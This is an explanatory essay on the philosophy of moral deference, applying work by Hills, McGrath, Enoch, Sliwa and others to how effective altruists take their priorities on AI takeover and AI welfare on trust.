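# Moral Deference and AI Priorities: When to Take Others' Value Judgements on Trust

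## What it means to defer on AI priorities

Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement try to find out which ways of helping others do the most good, and then act on the answer. Much of the movement's early work concerned global poverty, but it has since become a large source of people and money for AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Few members have time to work out from scratch which problems deserve their careers and donations, so many take at least part of the answer from someone else.

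People may defer to a senior figure such as the philosopher William MacAskill, who helped to found the effective altruism movement. Often they defer to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that now concentrates on helping people make AI go well. In a 2024 survey, 59 per cent of the members who responded said it was important in getting them involved. Funders also have influence, because projects need money. In 2023 one foundation, Open Philanthropy, supplied around 70 per cent of the funding for building the movement.

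Experienced members also defer. In Charity Entrepreneurship's *Deference Culture in EA* (2022), Joey Savoie described frequent conversations with highly involved people who had never looked into their choice of cause or career themselves. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gave a personal example in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025). When people asked in 2016 why anyone concerned about AI should work on decision theory, Benson-Tilsen would explain how it might reveal what kinds of AI agent are possible. The explanation was sincere, but a franker answer would have started by saying that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, was working on it. Benson-Tilsen thinks such deference led the whole field to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build the technology.

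Members defer on moral questions as well as technical ones. One of them, Luise, asked in *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA* (2023) whether it was safe to assume the movement's usual positions in moral philosophy. A commenter replied that nobody should feel compelled to follow the consensus.

### Moral testimony and moral deference

Moral testimony is telling someone that an act or outcome is right, wrong, good or bad, as something for them to believe. Moral deference is adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, instead of relying on one's own judgement. The other person need not give reasons, or even speak. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the Princeton philosopher said that pulling a face when asked "is eating meat wrong?" could be enough for someone to defer to.

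Philosophers distinguish between impure and pure moral deference. In impure moral deference, the listener relies on someone who knows more of the non-moral facts. McGrath's example is a student who writes down a history lecturer's verdict that one particular Nazi was morally the worst, trusting the lecturer's knowledge of what each man did. In pure moral deference, the other person has no extra facts, and the listener relies on their moral judgement alone. McGrath's example is a husband who has studied the ethics of factory farming and thinks eating meat is fine. When his wife tells him it is immoral, he believes her and becomes a vegetarian, but the only reason he can give his friends is that she said so.

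It can be hard to tell which kind a given case is. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, notes that a purely moral statement can convey factual information. Suppose two friends both believe that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain, and one of them is an expert on which creatures feel pain. When the expert says "eating fish is wrong", the other can infer that fish feel pain and then reach the moral conclusion on their own. For the same reason, Fletcher says, a moral verdict from a clear-headed hedonistic utilitarian (someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter) amounts to a report about net pleasure, at least for a listener who knows the speaker's theory. The philosophical puzzle concerns cases where the testimony is the listener's only ground for the moral belief.

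This matters in a movement whose members often share a moral outlook. If two people already agree on what is morally important, they may be exchanging forecasts even when they appear to be exchanging moral judgements.

### Directions to the stadium

Fletcher opens with a holidaymaker who has tickets to a boxing match but does not know the way. A friend says that the stadium is on 21st Street, and the holidaymaker sets off. The friend then says that it is morally wrong to watch boxing. The holidaymaker, taking the friend to be reliable on this too, goes back to the hotel.

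Taking directions on trust seems quite ordinary, even from a passing stranger, but taking a moral judgement on trust seems peculiar. Pure moral deference seems more problematic than pure deference in many other domains, a contrast Fletcher calls the asymmetry. This impression might turn out to be mistaken.

Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, suggests that deferring on a moral question takes a better reason than deferring on an ordinary factual or scientific one. A diner who could work out the tip can let a companion do it just for convenience, but someone who lets another person judge whether a war is unjust needs a better reason than that. On Fileva's account, such reasons may exist in many cases. Many people also find it odd to take someone's word that a painting is beautiful.

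Paulina Sliwa, Daniel Groll and Jason Decker do not accept that there is an asymmetry to explain. They argue that the odd cases are mostly ones in which the listener should already have known the answer. A person who believed that two and two make four only because a friend said so would look just as strange. McGrath grants part of this, agreeing that it would be weird to defer to someone about the weather outside while standing at a window with them. Fileva answers that the unease persists when the moral question is hard and contested, which is where one would expect help to be most welcome.

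Pessimists think something is wrong with pure moral deference, but they disagree about what. The leading candidate is lack of understanding. Optimists hold that moral deference is often acceptable and sometimes required. The dispute continues. Williamson argued in 2025 that unease about pure moral deference reflects a parochial attachment to autonomy, and McGrath (2026) defended that unease against both him and Sliwa in *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, an August talk in Canberra.

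### Believing someone and going along with them

People also use "deferring" for something that involves no trust in anyone's judgement. In a 2022 post, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the movement, called this deferring to authority and distinguished it from epistemic deferring. People defer epistemically when they give someone else's view more weight than their own because that person is better placed to know, as when a visitor asks a local where to get good coffee. Deferring to authority means going along with a view because a role or agreement calls for it. For example, a guest helping to cook dinner cuts the carrots the way the host likes them, while still thinking another way is better.

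According to EA Forum's *Epistemic deference*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, a person who defers may update towards what others believe even after hearing their reasons and finding them unpersuasive. In *Why You Ought to Defer*, the philosophers Pearlman and Williams draw a related distinction between believing a claim because one trusts the speaker and acting appropriately in response to it.

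If a grantmaker's director decides to fund work against AI takeover, the scenario in which AI systems seize control from humans, an employee may privately think that some other problem matters more and still do the job well. The employee has not adopted the director's moral view, so the puzzle about boxing does not arise. Cotton-Barratt worries that the two kinds of deferring are hard to keep separate in practice. Because a boss usually does know more about what needs doing, staff can come to believe an assumption they adopted in order to work together. Cotton-Barratt advises on when each kind of deferring makes sense and urges people to stay conscious of which one they are doing.

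### One recommendation, taken apart

In 2025 MacAskill wrote a memo for a meeting of the movement's leading figures. It recommended that EA take on the mission of making the transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. By AGI MacAskill means, roughly, AI that can do almost any task as well and as cheaply as a human expert. Work against takeover would continue. Alongside it the movement would spread people and money over neglected areas:

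- AI welfare, which concerns the interests of AI systems themselves
- AI character, meaning how AI systems should behave and what dispositions they should have
- concentration of power, including the danger that a small group uses AI to stage a coup
- AI persuasion and the governance of space, among others

MacAskill suggested that perhaps 15 per cent of members should work mainly outside the movement's classic causes for now, rising to 30 per cent or more. The memo's central claim is that these areas together matter at least as much as preventing engineered pandemics and solving the technical problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

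Much of the case depends on factual questions, including how soon AGI will arrive, how likely takeover is, and how tractable the work is. MacAskill concedes that work in the newer areas is less valuable if AGI is only about three years away, and that the main arguments may look very weak to someone who thinks takeover very probable. AI safety attracts people with fellowships and high salaries, while many of the other areas have almost no pipeline, so they have more work left to do but cannot yet absorb many recruits.

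The rest depends on values. Readers have to decide how much future people count, including people who will exist only if things go well. They also have to decide whether AI systems count, and how much. Whether these systems have experiences is a very hard question of fact, but what we would owe them if they did is a moral question. Finally, readers need some view of what makes a future good, beyond humanity's survival.

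Invented figures show how much these choices can do. Suppose two people agree that a given sum, spent against takeover, would cut the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, that is 80,000 present lives saved in expectation. They also agree that survival would lead to a trillion future people, so the same grant brings about 10 million future lives in expectation. Spent on AI welfare, the money would spare a million AI systems from serious suffering, and both accept that these systems can suffer. Let *f* be the weight of one future life, and *a* the weight of sparing one AI system, each measured against saving one person alive today. Then:

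- value of takeover work = 80,000 + 10,000,000 × *f*
- value of AI welfare work = 1,000,000 × *a*

| Weight on a future life (*f*) | Weight on an AI system (*a*) | Takeover work | AI welfare work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80,000 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 180,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,080,000 | 1,000,000 |

AI welfare comes out ahead only when *a* is greater than 0.08 + 10*f*. Although the factual assumptions are the same in all three rows, the order reverses between the first row and the second, then reverses again in the third because future lives are given a weight of one per cent.

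The question of what makes a future good works the same way. Suppose a grant could lower either the chance of AI takeover or the chance of a permanent human dictatorship by the same amount, and that takeover would destroy everything of value. A donor who thinks the dictatorship would keep nine tenths of the value of a free future will rate the work against takeover ten times as highly. Another donor, who thinks it would keep only one tenth, will rate the two nearly equally, and may then choose the work against dictatorship because fewer people are doing it.

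MacAskill thinks the weight on future people matters less than it seems, because he expects the transition to be so fast that ordinary concern for future generations is enough to support the case. He may well be right, but his reply depends on a forecast and doesn't settle how much AI systems count.

So a member who adopts MacAskill's ranking because it is MacAskill's is deferring in two ways. On timelines and tractability the deference is impure, like the student's trust in the history lecturer. On the weights it is pure, unless the member already shares MacAskill's values and is using the ranking as evidence about the facts. The ranking alone does not show how much of the deference is of each kind. MacAskill did not ask for this kind of trust and, in the memo, tells people to figure out for themselves where they would have the most impact.

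### How much the values decide

Savoie thinks a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible, with high confidence, should defer to the charity evaluator GiveWell's research on malaria. He sees less reason to defer to GiveWell on how to weigh saving a life against raising someone's income, because more research does much less to settle that question.

In a 2022 post on the EA Forum, James Özden speculated that many members of the community decide what counts as "the most good" largely by moral intuition. One of his examples was an estimate that work on animal welfare could be 10,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. The estimate gave a chicken twice the moral weight of a human. If a chicken has a thousandth of a human's weight, Özden still put the advantage at around tenfold, though dividing the original estimate by 2,000 gives fivefold. If a chicken has no moral weight,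 the advantage disappears. The facts about farms are the same in all three cases. Özden also drew a flowchart in which the answers to two such moral questions led to quite different causes.

One commenter agreed that moral intuitions are pretty decisive but thought that facts matter about as much. If people did not farm chickens in enormous numbers, the movement would not prioritize chicken welfare, and if AGI seemed impossible or much further off, AI would rank lower among extinction risks. On this view, intuition mostly explains which of the movement's broad causes a member picks. Facts explain why the movement has those causes in the first place, and much of how members choose between projects within them.

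Özden replied that members mostly agree about the facts, and that research can resolve the remaining factual disputes, so moral disagreements end up deciding priorities. That is plausible for chickens, where the number slaughtered each year is recorded, but much less so for AI. Members disagree sharply about how likely takeover is and how soon AGI will come, and the strength of MacAskill's own case depends on the answers. Someone choosing a career this year also has to decide before research can settle these questions.

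## The case for forming one's own moral view

A donor who has to choose a cause now may well take the moral part of the answer on trust. Suppose a donor named Nadia hears from people she admires that preventing human extinction comes first, and believes it because they do. Suppose also that they are right and that she has good reason to think them reliable. Nadia has then quickly learned something true and important. Anyone who argues for forming one's own moral view has to explain what she is still missing.

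### Knowing that and understanding why

The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills (2013) gives the best-known explanation in *Moral Testimony*, which has the same title as Fletcher's article. She first rejects two simpler explanations. The first is that there is no moral knowledge to pass on. If that were so, people ought to stop making moral judgements altogether, but those who refuse to defer want to make up their own minds. The second is that nobody can tell who the moral experts are. Hills answers that a person only needs someone who is right about the question at hand, and that general doubts about people's reliability in ethics count just as much against one's own judgement.

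So Hills accepts that Nadia can know that preventing extinction comes first. What Nadia lacks is an understanding of why. To understand why a moral claim is true, a person must believe the claim, believe the correct reason for it, and grasp that reason well enough to do six things:

- follow someone else's explanation of why the claim is true
- explain it in their own words
- draw the conclusion from the reason
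- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, from the reason that applies there
- give the right reason when they have only the conclusion
- give the right reason for the conclusion in a similar case

Nobody can understand why a false claim is true, so the account only covers cases where the speaker is right. Understanding consists largely of abilities, so a speaker can't usually pass it on to a listener like a fact. Nadia's friends could tell her their reason as well as their conclusion, but she would still need practice in using that reason.

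Suppose a laboratory asks Nadia to fund some safety tests. The tests would slightly lower the chance of human extinction, but they would also cause a million AI systems severe distress, and Nadia accepts that these systems can suffer. Whether she should fund them depends on why preventing extinction comes first. If the reason is that extinction would kill everyone alive today, enough suffering among AI systems might outweigh a very small reduction in the risk. If the reason is that extinction would prevent a vast number of good future lives, even a tiny reduction could be worth more than the suffering. But Nadia should then ask whether some of those lives would belong to AI systems, and how a society that runs such tests would treat them. If the reason is that human survival outranks anything that could happen to a machine, she can fund the tests without weighing the suffering or considering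 how AI systems would be treated in the future.

Nadia doesn't know which reason her friends had in mind. She can repeat their conclusion, but extending it to the new case takes the fourth ability on the list, which she lacks, so she can only go back and ask them.

### Acting for the right reasons

Hills thinks that moral understanding helps people cope with new cases, and that good character and morally worthy action require it. An action is morally worthy when it is right and the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest, and only the first acts worthily. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said it was right. This shopkeeper may mean well, but is responding to another person's verdict and not to whatever makes honest dealing right. Hills argues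 that a virtuous person is directly sensitive to moral reasons. Such a person will happily take advice and talk a problem through, since that exercises understanding, but will tend not to accept a bare verdict.

Some philosophers argue that acting on trust can have moral worth. Julia Markovits compares it to taking medicine on a doctor's word. The doctor's advice gives the patient a good reason to take the medicine, so a patient who acts on it has surely done the right thing for the right reason. Hills objects that this makes it hard to say what the doctor has that the patient lacks. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that people can learn moral reasons from testimony and act for those reasons. If Nadia's friends tell her that extinction would cut off billions of good lives, and she donates to protect those lives, it seems strained to insist that she is acting only on her friends' say-so. Hills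 accepts that testimony can pass on knowledge of the reasons but denies that it lets a person act for them, because knowing a reason falls short of understanding it. Jones and Schroeter's objection is strongest when the friends explain their reasons and much weaker when they give Nadia only a slogan.

Hills thinks relying on moral testimony is usually less than ideal but only sometimes unacceptable. Some people should practise their moral judgement, while others do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Hills compares this to temperance. A temperate person would stop after one glass of wine. Some people who lack temperance should try to do the same, because they will manage it and improve, but others would fail and shouldn't try.

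Sarah McGrath reaches a similar conclusion, though she starts with a more generous view of testimony. In a summary of her book *Moral Knowledge*, McGrath (2023) maintains that any source of ordinary knowledge, including other people's word, can also be a source of moral knowledge. But testimony is often what David Enoch calls opaque evidence, which shows that a claim is true without showing why. A person whose moral belief rests on opaque evidence can't do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, even when the belief amounts to knowledge. They also can't give other people reasons for the belief, which we generally expect of anyone who takes a moral stand.

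The second of these shortcomings has exceptions. In Wilkinson's review, *Sarah McGrath. Moral Knowledge* (2021), a gravedigger talks a colleague out of robbing a corpse by reporting that their priest says it is wrong. If both gravediggers trust the priest, the report gives the colleague a reason to believe that the robbery would be wrong. Similarly, one member of the effective altruism movement could persuade another by citing advice from 80,000 Hours, if both trust the organization. Citing it would not persuade an outsider, though, and neither member could explain why the advice is correct.

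McGrath told Pierson and Gibert that she had never meant to oppose moral deference, and that dividing philosophers into optimists and pessimists was a mistake. She had wanted to explain why deferring to a moral expert seems odd when deferring to a physicist doesn't. She was once excited by the idea that moral knowledge involves caring, which nobody can acquire just by being told something. She gave up the idea because caring seems to follow belief: someone who comes to believe that they owe a friend more respect will normally start to feel and act differently.

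### Authenticity and artificial advisers

In her August 2026 talk, McGrath defended the right-reasons explanation against Sliwa and Williamson, who doubt that the oddness of moral deference needs a philosophical justification, and against philosophers who attribute it to inauthenticity. Andreas Mogensen proposed in 2017 that deferring on moral questions seems wrong because it clashes with being true to oneself. Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested this idea on 451 people in the United States. Some read about Eleanor, who gives up meat because a reliable friend tells her that eating it is wrong. Others read a version in which she hears the same thing, thinks it over and reaches the same conclusion. On a five-point scale, agreement that Eleanor was "being true to herself" averaged 2.50 when she deferred and 3.82 when she didn't. Readers also felt less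 positively about Eleanor when she deferred, and the authenticity ratings statistically accounted for part of that difference. In a second experiment, where the friend told Eleanor how to cook meat, readers felt no worse about her for taking the friend's word.

Authenticity seems to be part of why moral deference bothers people, but that doesn't show they are right to be bothered. Mogensen himself doubts that the ideal of authenticity withstands scrutiny. *Moral Deference and Authentic Interaction* (Skarsaune 2016) gives the ideal a firmer basis. When people act on their own moral judgement, others can get to know them and engage with them, and we sometimes want them to do so even if it makes them more likely to treat us wrongly. Skarsaune argues that in such cases we should act on our own judgement towards them too. This is plausible between friends, but it gives Nadia little reason not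 to defer on questions about future people or AI systems, who will never meet her and would presumably prefer her to get the answer right.

McGrath argued that her explanation does better than the authenticity accounts in a range of cases involving artificial moral advisers. Robert Howell's 2014 example of such an adviser was Google Morals, an app that answers any ethical question a user types in. An invented case shows how the two explanations might lead to different conclusions. Suppose an AI adviser has learned a user's values so well that it gives the answers the user would have reached after years of thought. A user who follows it may be entirely true to themselves, so the authenticity accounts give little reason to object. But the user still can't see what makes the answers right, and so can't act for those reasons.

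### Trust as a starting point

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell agrees with Hills that understanding matters for virtue and that testimony by itself gives only knowledge, but he sees nothing bad in accepting reliable testimony. Nadia had no understanding to lose when she believed her friends, and she may find it easier to work out why a claim is true once she knows that it is. If she had already understood the reasons, her friends' agreement would have made her more confident and might have kept her from abandoning a correct view. Chappell concludes that people may accept moral knowledge on trust but should still seek to understand the reasons behind it.

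Hills argued in 2010 that testimony is at best worthless as a basis for moral belief, because the person needs another basis anyway, and at worst makes them less likely to end up believing for the right reasons. "Worthless" is too strong if Nadia has to make a donation this month. Whether testimony does harm depends on whether people stop thinking once they have an answer. Some evidently do, as Savoie found among highly involved members. Chappell agrees that they shouldn't stop there, but one can object to that without rejecting testimony.

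Hills also drew the bolder conclusion that disagreement alone should not change a person's moral beliefs. The fact that someone holds an opposing view may be evidence for it, but can't explain why it is true. In *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, Fritz replies that people can respond to disagreement without deferring, by becoming less confident or suspending judgement. They defer only if they adopt the other side's belief because the other side holds it.

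Fritz imagines two careful thinkers, Ephraim and Wanda, who both form all their moral beliefs by weighing the reasons. But Wanda also becomes slightly less confident when she learns that the vast majority of people who have thought about a question for longer than she has disagree with her. She can still explain her beliefs, apply them to new cases and act for the right reasons, so she loses no understanding. Suspending judgement on a claim does mean giving up understanding of it for the time being, but so does suspending judgement to think longer, which nobody objects to. Suspending judgement also protects people from seeming to understand why a false claim is true. A member who believes that AI welfare should come first can't ignore the many thoughtful people who disagree just because pure moral deference is suspect.

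### A default that can give way

Jonathan Knutzen thinks something is wrong with moral deference but that Hills has misidentified it. In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, he points out that understanding is hard to achieve, so a case that rests on it will be strong for some people and questions and weak for others. By that reasoning, a person who is likely to come to understand the ethics of eating meat but not the ethics of torture has more reason to defer about torture, and less educated people should apparently defer more than their better educated friends. Knutzen finds this implausible and wants a reason that applies to nearly every competent adult. He also thinks moral worth can't be the basic explanation, since someone may defer precisely because they care about not wronging anyone.

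He also notices that keeping a moral belief on trust seems worse than forming one that way. Suppose a friend says that it would be wrong to hunt arctic foxes to extinction. Believing this at once on the friend's word is slightly odd, but still having no other reason to believe it twenty years later is disappointing. Neither would be a problem if the belief were about the foxes' mating habits. Knutzen therefore proposes a default against deferring, which a good enough reason can override. Crisp likewise interprets pessimism as a claim about one drawback of relying on moral testimony, which other considerations may outweigh.

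Knutzen supports the default with four values:

- **Justifying oneself to others.** Someone who gave up meat because Sam said so can cite only Sam's good judgement, when we wanted to know what is wrong with eating meat.
- **Correcting moral norms.** Accepted norms are often mistaken, and people who think independently are more likely to notice. People who defer add no thinking of their own and can help an error to spread.
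- **Belonging fully to the practice.** Morality binds everyone and carries heavy penalties. Without some grasp of its reasons, people would be living under something like a rule that they must hop on one foot at bus stops or face ostracism.
- **Reasoning well.** Beliefs taken on trust fill gaps in a person's moral map without showing how the parts connect, so they offer little guidance in new cases.

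None of these is a strong objection to deferring once and thinking later. Knutzen believes people clearly must defer when they have to act, the stakes are substantial and they reasonably believe that someone else is better placed to judge. Outside such cases, he thinks people may take some moral risk, just as parents may raise their own children even if someone else would do it better.

Choosing a cause within AI doesn't fit this test neatly. The stakes are very high, which favours deferring if someone else is better placed to judge. But a career lasts for decades, so a member who defers when choosing a first job has plenty of time to examine the reasons afterwards. On Knutzen's account, the demand to do so is strongest for a member who still cites the same organisation ten years later. Even then, he allows that some people may do more good by spending their time on something other than reflection.

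Fileva also defends a presumption against moral deference, but she doubts that lack of understanding explains it. People often rely on intuitions they can't explain. For example, many judge it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the five. Philosophers have struggled to explain the difference, yet few object to people trusting their intuitions about it. Fileva concludes that people are uneasy about moral deference because it involves relying on *other people's* understanding or feelings.

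Her explanation is that Western societies treat the search for moral truth as a form of self-government. Every competent adult has a duty to take part, by contributing arguments or simply by saying that a conclusion seems wrong. A habit of deferring would weaken the abilities people need to take part, so we discourage it. We don't expect the same in physics, because getting everyone's opinion wouldn't bring us closer to the truth.

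On this account, Nadia would do her part by reporting a strong sense that the AI systems' suffering matters, even if she couldn't explain it. She would still lack understanding by Hills's standard.

Fileva accepts that many religious and traditional communities leave moral judgement to authorities. She defends the Western practice of judging for oneself on the grounds that an authority may turn out to be selfish, and that even a very wise one can't take in every perspective. These are good reasons for a community to want many independent judges, but weaker reasons for each member to judge every question. A movement could have independent thinkers examining all its moral assumptions without every donor being one of them.

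### Savoie's advice to effective altruists

Savoie makes a similar point in *Deference Culture in EA*, his 2022 forum post. In a movement with a strong culture of deference, only a few people are in a position to notice what everyone else has missed. He thinks the right amount of deference depends on the question and on the person's experience. A driver who has never looked under the bonnet should trust the mechanic, while an enthusiast with thousands of hours of practice may know more than the mechanic about a rare part. His advice to defer to GiveWell on malaria but less on trading income against lives deals with the question. For the person, he offers a rough guide:

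| Experience | Example of what to defer on | Example of what to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Low: one book, an hour a week or less for under a year | Which specific charities are best | Whether GiveWell is the best charity evaluator |
| Medium: three books, one or two years in a local group | Which possible new causes deserve consideration | Which cause to focus on |
| High: two years leading a group, one year at an EA organisation | What a particular organisation should plan to do | One's own ethical and epistemic trade-offs |
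| Very high: years of full-time work, including on questions about the movement itself | How charities doing similar work compare | The main weaknesses of current EA views, and how to act on them |

Investigating means reading the original arguments and their best critics. Asking the leader of a local group would just be deferring to someone else.

Savoie illustrates the guide with two donors. John has read one book, has an established career outside the movement and gives 10 per cent to charities GiveWell recommends, which Savoie considers ideal. Sally has worked in the movement for years and knows of opportunities that most members have missed. She spends dozens of hours investigating them, then splits her money evenly between the EA funds because their grantmakers have more experience. Savoie sees this as a real loss, partly because the funds' decisions depend much more on values than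 John's choice does.

In the comments, Stefan Schubert objected that many members defer too little, since very smart people have usually thought about these issues for longer than their critics. Savoie answered that people who go along with a large organisation or an experienced member often fail to notice the ethical assumptions they are adopting. They think they are doing something like trusting a doctor to read a scan, but they are also accepting a view on how much animals matter or how to weigh income against health. He said organisations have usually given these questions less thought. The time people have spent thinking about an issue can also be a misleading guide, because an institute may hire people who already share its outlook.

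This warning is in tension with his table. Savoie suggests that members choose a cause at the medium level but examine their ethical trade-offs only at the high level, after perhaps three years of work in the movement. Yet the choice between preventing AI takeover and protecting AI systems can depend on those trade-offs. A member who follows the table in order could choose a cause using someone else's moral weights and build a career on it before asking whether they agree with those weights.

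## The case for relying on others' moral judgement

Working out moral weights for oneself can also put others at risk. If a donor wrongly concludes that AI systems don't matter, the systems might suffer for the mistake, but the donor won't. David Enoch, the best-known defender of moral deference, bases his argument on this risk.

### Enoch's deciding vote

Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, imagines an Israeli narrator who gets carried along by public feeling whenever a war breaks out. The war seems justified for the first days or weeks, then seems plainly wrong, and the narrator is ashamed of having missed this. A colleague called Alon has made the criticisms the narrator later accepts from the first day of each war. When another war begins, the narrator has the deciding vote on funding it. The narrator studies the facts and thinks the war is justified, but Alon says it isn't.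 Alon knows no relevant facts that the narrator doesn't, so following him would be pure moral deference.

The argument then goes like this:

1. Someone who acts on a mistaken moral view may wrong other people.
2. Other things being equal, people have a duty to keep that risk as low as they can.
3. Alon's record shows that he is more likely than the narrator to be right about this war.
4. Following Alon therefore exposes people to less risk of being wronged.
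5. So the narrator should believe Alon and vote against the war.

In the abstract of *Moral Deference*, a version of the same paper, Enoch adds that deferring in such cases can be admirable as well as obligatory.

Suppose, for illustration, that the narrator gets 60 per cent of such votes right and Alon gets 80 per cent right. Over 100 votes, the narrator would make 40 mistakes when voting alone and 20 when following Alon. If each mistake wrongs 1,000 people, deferring to Alon would spare 20,000 people.

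That result depends on knowing both percentages. Suppose the narrator knows only that Alon is either a good judge who is right 80 per cent of the time or a confident talker who is right 40 per cent of the time. If *p* is the probability that Alon is the good judge, the chance of being right by following him is 0.8*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), or 0.4 + 0.4*p*.

| Probability that Alon is a good judge (*p*) | Chance of being right by following Alon | Chance of being right alone | Safer choice |
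|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 60% | Judge alone |
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% | No difference |
| 0.75 | 70% | 60% | Follow Alon |
| 1 | 80% | 60% | Follow Alon |

The narrator also has to know how reliable they are themselves. If they are right 70 per cent of the time, *p* must exceed 0.75 before deferring is safer. The duty also holds only if other things are equal, including how serious the mistakes are. If Alon's 20 mistakes wronged 3,000 people each and the narrator's 40 wronged 1,000 each, following Alon would wrong 60,000 people instead of 40,000, even though he is right more often.

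Dowding (2023), in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, agrees that the narrator should vote against the war but denies that this shows Alon to be a moral expert. The only evidence that Alon was right about earlier wars is that the narrator later came to agree with him. So the narrator is acting on a prediction of what they will think once the excitement has passed, and Alon is useful because he stays calm.

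Dowding's explanation fits the example well, but it requires the narrator to judge independently at some later point, which limits how widely the example applies. A donor who adopts MacAskill's weight on future people may never judge it independently. If the donor still agrees after ten years among colleagues who use the same weight, the agreement may owe more to the colleagues' influence than to the weight being correct.

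A pessimist can also accept voting on Alon's advice. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, allows that people might almost always have to defer when finding out for themselves would be too burdensome, because otherwise they are liable to do something impermissible. It would still have been better to get the same knowledge without deferring. This is probably the best reply to Enoch, but it leaves his practical conclusion unchanged, since the narrator still votes as Alon advises and only has something to regret.

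Enoch agrees that moral deference seems fishy, and he traces the feeling to the emotions that accompany moral judgement. A person who sees why the war is wrong may be horrified by the deaths themselves, which philosophers call a *de re* concern. Someone who has only Alon's word can at most be troubled that the war is wrong, whatever makes it so, which is a *de dicto* concern. Enoch thinks this difference explains the unease but gives no one a reason to ignore a better judge.

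### Asking a friend

People take moral advice all the time. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) describes a couple, Tom and Sara, whose families have both offered money for their wedding. They can't decide whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are richer, for more. The paper also describes a journalist leaving for a conflict zone who wonders whether dodging her family's questions would amount to lying. In each case they ask a friend whose judgement they trust, and nobody finds this strange.

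Sliwa gives two reasons why the friend may be better placed to judge. One is bias. Tom and Sara will have to pay for whatever their parents don't, so it suits them to think that asking is fair. They can know that they are biased without knowing how far to correct for it. The other is skill, since applying a moral concept takes practice, like reading an X-ray. A student from a minority group may be better than her white classmates at telling whether a joke is racist or just tasteless. Doctors consult colleagues for the same reasons, such as when the patient is a friend or the type of scan is unfamiliar.

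Hills would say that these people are taking advice, which they can weigh for themselves, rather than simply believing what they hear. Sliwa answers that perhaps they should avoid weighing it further. If the friend says that asking for more would be unfair, and Tom and Sara keep thinking about it, they may well talk themselves into the answer that saves them money.

Dowding thinks Sliwa's characters mostly want facts or reassurance and end up acting on their own reasons. But Tom and Sara could know exactly how his parents would react and still not know whether the request was fair. Sreenivasan's *A Plea for Moral Deference* (2015) gives a case where this reply is even harder to make. A poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview, and the host, who has a tiny flat, doesn't know whether generosity requires paying for a hotel. The host asks Gina, a model of generosity. She says it doesn't,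 and the host believes her simply because she is reliable about such things. Sreenivasan sees nothing regrettable in this. Some adults have learned more about morality than others, just as parents have learned more than their children, and the gap doesn't disappear when the children turn eighteen. But the host must know that Gina is reliable, which is a stronger condition than Gina being reliable.

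Sliwa also answers the complaint that people who act on trust don't act for the right reasons. Someone who asks a better judge because they want to avoid doing wrong is already acting in a morally worthy way. Refusing to ask in order to earn more credit for the eventual act would be worse. She compares the complaint to worrying about whether a weak swimmer gets full moral credit for calling someone else to save a drowning child.

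If relying on others' moral judgement is so ordinary, the cases where it seems odd need another explanation. Sliwa attributes the oddness of some cases to ignorance of the obvious, as when a man phones a friend to ask whether saving a drowning child is worth ruining his suit. She attributes that of others to ulterior motives, as when someone consults her mother about every hard choice so that she can blame her mother afterwards.

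If Eleanor sincerely wants to do right when she gives up meat on a friend's word, neither explanation fits her case. Sliwa says the problem is that eating meat is controversial. Thoughtful people disagree about it, and Eleanor might have come away with the opposite belief if she had asked a different reliable friend. The owner of a disputed Monet is in the same position, because distinguished experts support both sides and the owner can't tell which is right. Sliwa concludes that testimony can't settle controversial questions, whether moral or non-moral. In a footnote, she says that someone who became a consequentialist on another person's word would not be justified in the belief.

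This concession matters more for AI priorities than the rest of her argument, because how much future people count and whether AI systems count at all are among the most controversial moral questions. By Sliwa's standard, a member may reasonably rely on a trusted colleague's judgement about whether it would be fair to leave a project halfway through, but not about how much a future life counts. Enoch's narrator avoids this difficulty, if at all, because Alon has a record of judging earlier wars, and nobody has a comparable record on the value of the far future.

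Pessimists can reply more directly that the explanations optimists have offered, even taken together, don't cover every troubling case of moral deference, as Lewis (2020) argues. Deferring to Howell's Google Morals app may be one of the cases they miss. Suppose the app had a flawless record and a well-meaning user asked it a question hard enough to excuse not knowing the answer. This would rule out obvious ignorance, bad motives and doubts about the source, yet many people would still feel that something was missing.

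### A local taste for autonomy

Timothy Williamson doubts that the feeling deserves so much respect. His 2025 book, *Good as Usual*, defends a position he calls anti-exceptionalist. Clarke-Doane (2026) summarises it in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* as the view that moral language often expresses truths that don't depend on anyone's mind, and that people know many of them. If moral knowledge is so ordinary, we would expect it to spread by word of mouth like other knowledge.

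Williamson's *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge* (2022) had already applied this outlook to testimony. Williamson suggests that hostility to moral deference may partly express the individualism of some Western societies, since many other societies don't share this hostility. He imagines a woman of wide experience whom people consult in difficult conflicts. Almost everyone who looks back on the outcomes of her advice thinks them fair. It doesn't seem crazy for people to believe that she understands moral matters better than they do, or to follow her advice without second-guessing it.

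Williamson's deferential agent follows the wise woman because doing so gives the best chance of treating other people properly, which comes before protecting one's own autonomy. Some philosophers would call this spineless, but the agent replies, "It's not just about me; this decision impacts other people." The agent probably won't understand why her answer is right, but refusing to listen wouldn't give her that understanding either. Williamson adds that someone who defers about their own interests lacks understanding in the same way.

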